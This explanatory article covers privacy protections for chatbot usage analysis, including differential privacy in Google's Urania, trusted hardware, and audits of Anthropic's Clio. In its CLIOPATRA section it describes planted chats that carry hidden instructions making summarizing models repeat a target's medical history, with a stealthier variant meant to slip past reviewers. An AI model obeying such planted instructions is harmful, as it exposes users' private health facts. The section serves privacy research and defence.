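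Differential privacy limits this kind of inference by adding random noise, so that a report is almost equally likely whether or not the data include any one record. Google researchers built Urania to produce summaries like Clio's with this guarantee.

### What the guarantee promises

Let M be a program that takes a dataset and produces a partly random output, and let x and x′ be any two datasets that differ by one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set of possible outputs E,

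Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

For example, x could be a provider's conversations, including the one in which Marta, the bakery worker, confessed her gambling losses, and x′ the same conversations without hers. E could be all reports that mention hidden gambling. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if such a report had a 10% chance of appearing without Marta's conversation, it would have at most about an 11% chance with it. The inequality also holds with x and x′ swapped, so her conversation can't make the report much less likely either.

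ε limits how much the output can reveal about one record, whatever else the reader knows. Annamalai and colleagues describe this as a limit on how well an adversary can tell the two datasets apart. Suppose a neighbor thinks there is a 1% chance that the data include Marta's conversation. If δ is zero, a report can multiply the odds by at most e<sup>ε</sup>.

| ε | e<sup>ε</sup> | Highest level to which a report could raise a 1% suspicion |
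|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 99.6% |

These are worst cases. A report with ε = 10 may reveal nothing about Marta, but the mathematics no longer promises much.

δ allows for rare failures of the ε limit. A program that published each full conversation with a probability of 0.00001 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001, yet it would publish about ten of every million conversations. δ should therefore be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

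The guarantee protects individuals, not groups, so it doesn't prevent a published finding from stigmatizing everyone who speaks a particular language.

### The coin flip as a privacy mechanism

Randomized response, the survey technique in which a coin sometimes determines the answer, satisfies this definition. In the version with two flips, a student who has cheated says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, while one who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. Cheating makes a "yes" three times as likely and a "no" a third as likely. Since 3 = e<sup>ln 3</sup>, the design gives each student's true answer a guarantee of ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0. A researcher who thought a student had a 20% chance of having cheated could raise that estimate to at most 43% after hearing "yes".

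With randomized response, students add the noise before the researcher learns anything. A provider that already holds the data can add noise once, to the total, and needs far less of it. Providers usually use Laplace noise, which is most often close to zero and takes a value z with density (ε/2)e<sup>−ε|z|</sup>. For 1,000 students and ε = ln 3, the coins alone create a 95% margin of error of about 54 students, compared with about three for Laplace noise on the total.

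Urania uses the more accurate method, which requires people to trust whoever holds the data. It therefore protects users from readers of Google's reports but not from Google.

### From conversations to keywords

Suppose Marta had confided in Gemini, Google's assistant, instead of Claude. As in Clio, a model would write a short summary of her conversation, and software would convert the summary into an embedding.

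Urania then runs a version of k-means that adds noise to limit any single conversation's influence on the cluster centers. This step outputs only the centers. Urania uses the list of which conversations belong to which cluster internally but never releases it, because the list would not be private. It counts the conversations nearest to each center, adds noise to the counts and skips clusters whose noisy count is too low.

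Urania samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Marta's might be "debt", "gambling" and "marriage". Urania counts how often each keyword appears in the cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. The five-keyword limit caps how much one conversation can change the counts.

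The keyword list must also be private, because a list drawn directly from users' conversations could include the name of Marta's bakery. The researchers tried several solutions. In one, a model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation, and Urania again uses noisy counts to keep only those that many conversations share. Another takes the list from WildChat, which is already public.

Finally, a model writes a name and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It sees only the selected keywords and never the conversations.

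Each use of the private data adds to the total ε, which is the sum of the ε values for the cluster centers, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts, plus the ε for the keyword list if it comes from the same conversations.

### Why the written summary costs no extra privacy

The final step adds nothing to ε because of a property of differential privacy called post-processing. If a model turns keywords into descriptions by a fixed rule, the description mentions secret debts exactly when the keywords are ones that lead the model to mention them. The inequality already limits how much Marta's conversation can change the probability of getting such keywords, so the same limit applies to the probability that the description mentions secret debts. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the argument applies to each random choice separately.

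Urania's privacy argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, because the model that writes the description isn't given conversations or summaries of them. In Clio, the model that names a cluster reads summaries of its conversations, so a malicious instruction hidden in one conversation might make the model repeat another user's secret.

However, a private description can still be wrong. Given the keywords "debt", "secret" and "partner", a model might write about people hiding affairs, even if the users were hiding debt from their partners. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) makes this point and proposes software that compares a summary's topics, numbers and rankings with the released data.

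### How much the noise removes

*Urania* tests the system on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Clio's code wasn't available, so the researchers built a simplified version of it without formal privacy guarantees and treated its topics as the correct ones. They also used a language model to compare the two systems' summaries of the same conversations. The total ε in the table includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

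| Setting | Total ε | Topics also found by Urania | Comparisons in which the model preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | 91% | – |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Even the most private setting gives a weak privacy guarantee for a single conversation, and it loses more than nine in ten topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, partly because the noise placed many cluster centers far from any conversation. Between the first two private settings, the number of clusters fell by 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. The researchers suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which kinds from their test.

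Google's announcement, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025), highlights the preference scores, which look better. These scores stayed between 62% and 69% while topic coverage fell sharply, so they can't be measuring what the reports leave out. When the model scored each summary separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania lost the subject and put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers suggest that a word such as "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list. Marta's conversation could end up under "personal finance" in the same way if the list lacked "gambling".

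Noise can also introduce a subject that no conversation in the cluster mentioned. In the high-privacy setting, the noise added to each keyword count has a scale of 5. If 200 keywords never came up in a cluster, noise alone would usually push the count for at least one of them above 20. In a cluster of 150 conversations, that keyword could outrank one that really appeared in 15 people's conversations.

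### A weak test of privacy

The researchers also tested whether an outsider could tell from the published summaries that a sensitive conversation was in the data. They created 99 conversations on general topics and one on a sensitive health matter, then ran each system 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half the runs. A simple detector measured how closely any published summary resembled the sensitive conversation.

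They scored the detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random run with the conversation above a random run without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Knop and Liu conclude that Urania offers "significantly stronger protection". But with 100 runs of each kind, each score has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

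The test used ε = 21, which allows the odds to change by a factor of more than a billion, so the good result can't come from the formal guarantee. The simplified Clio also lacked Clio's minimum cluster sizes and final privacy audit. A serious comparison would need a deliberate attack on each complete system.

### Who disappears

A provider that looks for topics nobody anticipated must decide which are common enough to publish. The standard method adds Laplace noise to each topic's count and publishes the topic only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) traces this method to early work on releasing search queries.

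Suppose each person can count toward only one topic, and Marta is the only one who raised hidden gambling. Publishing the topic would reveal that someone like her is in the data. Her topic has a true count of 1, and the chance that noise lifts it above a threshold T is ½e<sup>−ε(T−1)</sup>. Setting this equal to δ gives

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

This is the simplest case of a formula in *Differentially Private Set Union* (2020). With δ = 0.00001, the threshold is about 12 at ε = 1 and about 109 at ε = 0.1. The table shows the chance that a topic appears.

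| People who raised the topic | Chance of appearing at ε = 1 | Chance of appearing at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.002% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 0.007% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 20% |
| 150 | nearly 100% | 99% |

Thresholds rise if one record can count toward several categories. At ε = 1, Urania's version of the formula, which uses whole-number noise, gives a threshold of 11 for one keyword per conversation and 55 for five.

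A topic can fall below the threshold because few people raise it or because few people in the sample speak the language it was raised in. Splitting a topic into several clusters makes this more likely, as it does with Clio's minimum cluster size. At ε = 0.1, a topic that 120 people raised would have an 83% chance of appearing, but if it were split into three clusters of 40, each would have only about a 0.05% chance. The prompt in the Urania paper also told the model to ignore conversations that weren't in English, which excludes people who wrote only in other languages before the software adds any noise.

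Marta might be glad that her secret doesn't appear in the report, but a safety team reading it would have no reason to write better guidance for people in her position.

A larger sample helps because the threshold doesn't grow with the number of conversations. If 120 people in a sample of a million raised the subject, about 1,200 would do so in a sample of ten million, far above the threshold of 109. A large provider can therefore report on fairly rare topics with strong privacy more easily than a small one can.

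Another solution is to name the topic in advance. If "hidden gambling" is on a fixed list, its presence in the report reveals nothing about users, so the provider can publish a noisy count without a threshold. At ε = 1, eight cases would be reported as roughly 5 to 11. At ε = 0.1, the margin of error would be about 30, too large to distinguish eight cases from none.

### One conversation or one person

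Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately. Knop and Liu describe ε as limiting the influence of "any single user's contributions", but the guarantee protects a user only if that user contributed a single conversation. The paper leaves protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work.

People often return to a painful subject. If Marta had 30 conversations about her gambling, the ε covering all of them would be up to 30 times as large. A guarantee of 0.1 per conversation would become 3 for Marta, so a report could multiply the odds by 20 instead of 1.1. Thresholds that count conversations would not protect her either. At ε = 1, the threshold of 12 is meant to hide a lone case, but 20 conversations from one person would almost certainly make the topic appear.

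Razeghi notes that such a user can influence both the clusters and the counts within several of them, so Urania can't offer a fixed guarantee per user without limiting each user's influence. Razeghi's own method limits it by clipping, which means adding up a user's contributions across a fixed list of topics and, if the total exceeds a limit B, scaling them all down to fit. Suppose B is 5 and Marta has 24 conversations about gambling and six about recipes. Clipping reduces her contributions to 4 and 1. The noise must then be large enough to hide a contribution of up to 5, so at ε = 1 the margin of error on a count is about 15 instead of 3.

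Clipping gives less weight to the heaviest users, which is a drawback when measuring emotional dependence, because repetition is its main sign. A safety team could instead measure the share of users who meet one criterion, such as returning to a subject at least ten times. Each user would then add at most one to the count.

Privacy loss also adds up across regular reports. If a provider published a report with ε = 1 every month from the same users' data, the total ε for a year could reach 12, even if each report protected whole users.

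### Urania on real Gemini conversations

Google has since used Urania on Gemini. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. The researchers did not read any prompts or look at users' images. They grouped the conversations into about 800 clusters and asked 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to remove a person from a picture. They excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

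The published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of zero, which is far stricter than any setting in the original tests. Random sampling can help achieve this, because most conversations never enter the analysis. For example, if a method with ε = 1 ran on a random 2% of conversations, the effective ε for any one conversation would be about 0.034.

The guarantee again covers single conversations, so a user with 50 image conversations would have a total ε of up to 2. A report could then raise a 1% suspicion about that user to about 7%. This user would still be better protected than a single conversation was in the original tests.

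The study wasn't designed to find hidden uses and probably couldn't have. For images that people made for fun or personal expression, the researchers kept only clusters that matched trends they had found in the press, social media and blogs. Someone who secretly edits a former partner back into family photographs follows no public trend, so this selection would omit that use, even without any noise, however many people shared it.

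### Sorting transcripts inside sealed hardware

Differential privacy limits what a report reveals, but the company still holds the conversations. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) introduced Google's "provably private insights", a system meant to keep the company from reading the data as well. It relies on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor and its memory that even the machine's operator should not be able to inspect. The processor also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, which outsiders can compare with published code.

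The first use is in Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. Before uploading a transcript, the phone checks that the server software appears in a public log, encrypts the transcript and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. A separate service, also inside sealed hardware, releases the decryption key only to software on that list. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, sorts each transcript into a category, such as reminders or business meetings. Other software counts the transcripts in each category, adds noise to the counts and releases the results.

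An analyst can change the question put to the model without weakening the privacy guarantee. Even if the question were "Is this Marta admitting that she gambles?", the answer would leave the hardware only as part of a noisy total. With ε = 1, a true count of 1 would be hard to distinguish from 0.

Every step that depends on the data needs differential privacy, including the choice of settings. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose data may fall only into a "normal" group or also into an "embarrassing" one. The system bases one setting on the 83rd percentile of the number of groups each user belongs to. An attacker could mix Alice's data with 82 fake users in one group and 17 in both. Alice would then rank 83rd of 100, so the exact percentile would equal her number of groups and reveal whether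 she is in the embarrassing one. The system therefore calculates the percentile with differential privacy too.

### What is in use

Recorder uploads transcripts only from people who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". That is clearer consent than a general privacy policy provides, although other people in a recording may not have agreed. The Recorder results come from voice recordings, so they don't measure hidden uses of chatbots.

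Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as ε = 1 for each user, but Cheu and colleagues explain that it applies to each upload. The two are the same only if a phone uploads just once in the period covered. If someone recorded a nightly diary about drinking and the phone uploaded five entries separately, that person's total ε could reach 5. Cheu and colleagues planned to add an encrypted identifier so the software could combine a person's uploads before limiting their influence.

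In June 2026, Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* reported that Google's production systems still ran only on ordinary processors, with the same small model and up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. Private clustering like Urania's remained a future use. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* described Google's first AI chip with this kind of protection, which may soon ease the hardware limit. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (October 2026) reported that Google has also extended the approach from counting to training models.

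The model's mistakes may distort the counts much more than the noise does. In a batch of 100,000 transcripts, noise at ε = 1 would change a category's count by about three. If the model wrongly put 1% of transcripts in that category, the count would rise by about 1,000. Google can calculate the effect of the noise exactly, but the sealed hardware prevents anyone from reading the transcripts to measure the model's errors, so researchers would have to estimate those errors on donated or synthetic recordings.

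### What people still have to trust

Users must trust AMD, which makes the processors, and assume that it isn't secretly working with Google. They also depend on outsiders to inspect the published code, since the public log protects users only if someone reads it. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't verify that the system deletes data on time. An operator could surround a real person's data with fake inputs, but differential privacy protects that person even if everyone else in the dataset is fake.

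The hardware is the largest uncertainty. Tandon's slides qualify the promise of confidentiality with a note about "known attacks on current hardware". Some of these attacks use side channels, which are clues such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology that protects Recorder's transcripts, lists several attacks published since 2024, including some that use cheap devices connected to a server's memory. Most attackers would find it hard to get the physical access this requires, but the company that owns the server already has it.

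*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on one generation of AMD server processors. It extracts a secret that lets an attacker forge the signed fingerprint. A phone could then send its transcripts to a server that only appeared to run the approved code. Refusing processors of that generation should stop this particular attack.

If the sealed hardware failed, the published totals would still have their noise, but the operator might be able to read the transcripts. Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to find more side-channel flaws, so they add a second layer of protection in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*. Phones encrypt their numbers so that the server can add them without decrypting any of them, and only the noisy total becomes readable. Google is introducing this for SafetyCore, an Android service whose features include protecting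 users from unwanted content. The method adds numbers that phones have already calculated, so it can't yet replace sealed hardware when a model on a server has to read what people said.

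## Attacks and audits: do the summaries reveal private facts?

Clio has no mathematical privacy guarantee, so researchers can only test its protection by trying to extract private facts from its summaries. In 2026, Annamalai and colleagues recovered people's diseases from a copy of Clio that they ran themselves, while privacy researchers at Imperial College London could not identify anyone in the summaries Anthropic was about to publish. Much of the difference arose because only Annamalai's team could add its own chats to the data.

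### How planted chats expose a person

A paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2026 describes the first team's attack, CLIOPATRA. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the person has. They also have a list of possible diseases, and know which models Clio uses and how many chats a cluster needs to be published. The attacker can open accounts and add chats to the sample, but sees only the published cluster names and descriptions.

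In these tests, the minimum cluster size was 50. The attacker adds 49 chats that resemble what the target probably wrote. If the target's chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description of it. Otherwise, Clio drops the cluster as too small. The minimum size doesn't hide the target among other users here, because the attacker wrote the other 49 chats. The planted chats also contain instructions meant to make the models that summarize chats and describe clusters repeat the target's medical history in the description.

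In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines calls this a new version of a decades-old attack on k-anonymity. He points out that Clio's designers left planted data off their list of the system's privacy risks.

### What the attacker recovered

Attacking real users would have been unethical, so Annamalai and colleagues had Claude write 100 chats about invented patients, based on synthetic medical records covering 47 diseases. They mixed each chat with 1,000 real chats from WildChat and attacked it separately. For comparison, they asked Claude to guess each patient's disease from the facts the attacker already knew, and it was right for 22% of them.

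| Models running the copy of Clio | Diseases recovered, out of 100 | Answers given when the attacker could abstain | Correct answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 39 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama | 42 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma | 44 | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen | 81 | 65 | 64 |

Claude models gave the best protection, perhaps because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for them. Even so, the attacker recovered 39% of the diseases, compared with 22% by guessing.

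Some of the 39% were lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever the summaries revealed nothing useful. The right-hand columns show a simpler version of the attack, which searched the summaries for the known facts and a disease, and gave no answer if it found no match. With Claude models, it answered for 17 patients and was right about all of them, while guessing would have been right for only about four. Across all four model families, 120 of 121 answers were correct, so an attacker who finds a match can be almost certain that the answer is right.

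These confident answers are stronger evidence than the gap between 39% and 22%, which depends on how well the attacker can guess. When the researchers gave the guessing model an example of each disease, its score rose to 36%. The simpler attack, with guesses filling in missing answers, then reached 44%, a gain of eight points, compared with 12 points when the guesses were weaker.

The team also tested a secret that nobody could guess. They wrote 100 chats asking for help building an app, each containing a random 24-character API key, which works like a password for software. With Claude models, the attacker recovered 56 of the keys. However, every chat asked Claude to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the summaries more likely to include it.

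The medical chats also made the attacker's task easier than it might be in practice. The researchers required every chat to state the patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease, but a real user might leave out one of these or spread them over several conversations. Many of the chats were about a relative, friend or patient of the user, so the person exposed might never have used the assistant.

### Why the safeguards let the facts through

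The attack depends on which details Clio keeps in its first step, when Claude writes a short summary of each chat. Before planting anything, the researchers checked the summaries of the 100 medical chats. Of these, 49% mentioned the disease, 53% the gender, 22% the age and 27% symptoms. Clio's summaries are meant to keep the subject of a conversation, which in a medical chat is often the disease.

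Annamalai and colleagues also ran Clio's final safeguard, the privacy auditor, on 163 descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. The auditor flagged none of them and rated more than half of them 5, the most private score. A stronger auditing model did no better.

The auditor was 98% accurate when Tamkin and colleagues tested it, but it checks for details that identify someone, not for sensitive facts. A description of a 47-year-old man with lung cancer and trouble breathing might fit thousands of people, so it gets a passing score of 3. But the attacker already knows who the man is and wants to learn about the cancer. The auditor may therefore have applied its scale correctly and still missed the leak.

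A human reviewer might notice a description that lists one patient's age, gender and symptoms. The researchers therefore built a stealthier version of the attack, which reduced the share of descriptions containing such details from 100% to about 15% with Claude models. This version exposed almost as many patients as the original. The researchers did not measure whether human reviewers would have let these descriptions through.

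### Larger samples reduce the risk

The attack becomes harder as the number of chats grows, because there are more clusters the target's chat could join. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one, the attacker confidently extracted the disease for 26% of targets with 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000, and 2% with 100,000.

The 2% is two of the 100 targets, so the true share could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%. It is also the risk to someone an attacker has singled out, not the share of all users whose secrets would leak. Anthropic's studies usually cover more chats than this. The outside research pilot used about 250,000 per team, and a study of general use covered 1 million. If the risk kept falling at the same pace, it would be roughly 0.5% with 1 million chats, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

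Cluster size probably matters too. The researchers set the average cluster size at 50 chats, which is also the minimum, so an attacker can more easily isolate one person with 49 planted chats. In a cluster of several hundred, the target's summary might not be among the 50 that the model reads to write the description.

An attacker can plant more than 49 chats to make the target's chat more likely to join them. When the researchers planted 1,000 among 100,000 chats, the target's chat joined them in 9% of cases with Claude models, compared with 5% when they planted 49. But with 1,000 planted, the model that describes the cluster would have only about a 5% chance of reading the target's summary, which implies that the attack would expose about one target in 220.

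### Urania under the same attack

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a simplified version of Urania, Google's differentially private system. Their version published clusters of any size and drew its keywords from a list that included every possible disease, both of which help the attacker. The table shows how often the attacker's confident answers were right.

| Models | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
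|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |
| Llama | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 25, an attacker who read "lung cancer" could not tell whether it came from the target's chat or from Urania's noise. The figures don't include how many targets the attacker gave an answer for, so we can't use them to calculate the share of people exposed.

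Both settings provide practically no formal guarantee, because a report could multiply the odds someone assigns to a suspicion by about 72 billion at ε = 25 and by about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> at ε = 50. Whatever protection Urania gave in this test came from how the noise happened to affect this particular attack, and a different attack might get around it.

The researchers chose these settings mainly for comparison with Clio's auditor, and acknowledge that real systems rarely use such large values. The main tests in *Urania* used a total ε of 5 to 17, which should resist the attack better but also loses more topics. Peter Kairouz of Google Research co-wrote the attack paper with two others and also helped create Urania, so the comparison isn't entirely independent. Other researchers can rerun the comparison because the team released its code.

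### Leaks without an attacker

Summaries can also reveal private facts when nobody is attacking the system. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with canaries, which are unique made-up strings such as email addresses and phone numbers. A canary that appears word for word in a published summary counts as a leak. The test used 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics, and 60% of the conversations were supposed to contain a canary. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and summarized each cluster by quoting example text from it.

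Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 (96.2%) leaked at least one, but only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8%) leaked. The rates differ because each summary quotes very little text. A typical cluster held about 35 canaries and revealed one. The cluster rate measures how often a published summary contains someone's details, while the canary rate is closer to the risk for any one person.

Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and added software that removes text matching known patterns, such as email addresses and phone numbers. With these defences, nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

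The removal software probably accounts for almost all of the reduction in leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries, and only two canary-containing clusters had not leaked in the first run. If the clusters and quotations were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 would have leaked with the minimum size alone. A minimum size keeps a provider from describing small groups, but a description of a large group can still quote one member.

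The zero result is less reassuring than it looks, because the software searched for patterns resembling the canaries and could not have recognized an unusual description that identifies someone. A summary that mentioned a baker in a small town who hides gambling losses from her husband would contain no suspicious pattern, but Marta's neighbors might recognize her.

The 96.2% figure also doesn't apply to Clio, because its models paraphrase conversations instead of quoting them. It does point to a risk for any company that illustrates its usage reports with real examples.

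### The Imperial College audit

Before Anthropic released the results of its outside research pilot in August 2026, it asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to look for private information in them. Anthropic gave the team the clusters it planned to publish, a document listing the privacy harms to look for, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. The team had two weeks to try to identify users or cause any of the other listed harms.

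The auditors did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster with high confidence to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept distinctive phrasing from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since the auditors could not connect the project to a particular person, small group or organization. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, change how Claude writes descriptions, and run the auditors' linking method on future releases.

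The finding still matters for hidden uses because, if distinctive phrases can survive both the summary and the cluster description, a cluster might also reveal which companion app or shared role-play prompt its members use. Someone who already knew that a friend used the app could then learn what its users tend to discuss, though the cluster alone would not identify its members.

The audit adds evidence that CLIOPATRA can't provide, because the audit used summaries of real Claude conversations, and those summaries had passed every safeguard, including a review by Anthropic's staff. But it could not test planted chats, since Anthropic had drawn the samples months earlier. The auditors also had no list of people known to be in the data. A harder test would include chats from consenting volunteers, give the auditors some facts about each volunteer, and measure how much more the auditors could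 learn.

Two weeks is also a short time compared with how long the data will be available. Anyone can download the clusters and search them again with better models in later years.

### Anthropic's threat model

A threat model describes the harms a system must prevent and the attacker it must withstand. Anthropic bases the attacker in its threat model on the "motivated intruder" in guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, a competent person who will use any public resource to identify someone. It also assumes that the intruder has access to the most capable AI models, knows how Anthropic's tool works, and has read everything published about a study.

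It counts four outcomes as harms:

| Harm | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|
| Linking a person to their use of Claude | Showing that a named person discussed their bankruptcy |
| Learning a sensitive fact about a person | Inferring that someone has a serious medical condition |
| Exposing a small group | Learning something sensitive about one local congregation |
| Exposing an organization | Finding a company's unannounced product plans |

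An attack can succeed without narrowing a cluster to one person. Anthropic considers it more serious to narrow a cluster to 20 candidates when its members want advice on ending a relationship than when they like swimming.

Anthropic treats an unintended disclosure as a problem only if it leads to one of the four harms. For example, if a table of 100 conversations reports that 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, a reader can work out that one showed high frustration, even if Anthropic withheld that category for being too small. If the categories described suicidal thoughts instead, the reader would learn that one person had a plan, but not who that person was.

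By this standard, CLIOPATRA causes harm, since inferring a medical condition is one of Anthropic's own examples of harm. The dispute is about whether anyone could carry out the attack. Anthropic considers planted chats possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats or which question Claude would answer about them. The planted chats would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough cluster, and get past both the auditor and human reviewers.

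### What the two sides disagree about

Annamalai and colleagues answer several of these points. The auditor failed their test, the stealthier attack is meant to fool human reviewers, and an attacker can compensate for sampling by planting more chats. The attacker can also make no guess when the attack fails and use only the answers that are almost certainly right.

They also argue that people can create the necessary accounts, since Anthropic has found networks of automated ones. They cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes a campaign that sent Claude nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes the campaign to Alibaba and says its purpose was to copy Claude's abilities, not to interfere with research. Some of this traffic may have come through business services that the research samples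 leave out.

The campaign shows that an attacker could plant enough chats, but the target's chat must also be in the sample. Suppose Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000. An attacker who wanted 49 planted chats in the sample would need to send about 49,000, less than 2% of the Alibaba campaign's daily peak. But if the target discussed the disease in only one chat, that chat would have a 0.1% chance of being sampled, which the attacker can't raise. If the attack worked 2% of the time when the chat was sampled, the overall chance of success would be about one in 50,000. A target with 100 chats about the disease would be at greater risk, because there would be nearly a 10% chance that the sample included at least one.

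The published tests always included the target's chat in the data, so their success rates overstate the risk to a targeted person when a study samples only a small share of conversations. The rates may be closer to the actual risk when a provider analyzes every conversation.

Anthropic could measure how often the attack would work on its current system by adding synthetic targets and planted chats to a real study, then publishing how many of the targets' secrets reached the final summaries. The same test could show whether human reviewers notice the attack. It could also include newer models, since the published attack used Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

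No experiment can settle how strong an attacker the system should withstand. As is usual in security research, Annamalai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the system is set up, and they treat the exposure of even a few people as a serious failure. They also consider an attack in which an outsider plants the chats and a curious employee reads the results. Anthropic assumes an outsider who sees only published data, and its threat model does not cover the company's internal use of the tool. Anthropic also weighs the effort of an attack against the reward.

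The right assumption depends partly on whom the user is hiding from. Marta's husband already knows her age and may suspect that she gambles, but he is unlikely to open thousands of accounts to confirm it. A government looking for a dissident might have the money and patience to do that.

The privacy risk also depends on who can read the summaries. Desfontaines concedes that Clio may not need differential privacy if Anthropic keeps the results internal, secures them well and analyzes only a sample. That concession does not cover the clusters Anthropic released publicly in August 2026, and the company hopes to expand the release program.

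Annamalai and colleagues argue that similar attacks could work against systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, but they have not built any. OpenAI's classifiers choose from fixed labels, so a planted chat could not make them repeat someone's words. However, an attacker with 99 accounts could bring a group with one other person up to OpenAI's minimum of 100 users, then subtract the accounts' known contributions to learn about that person.
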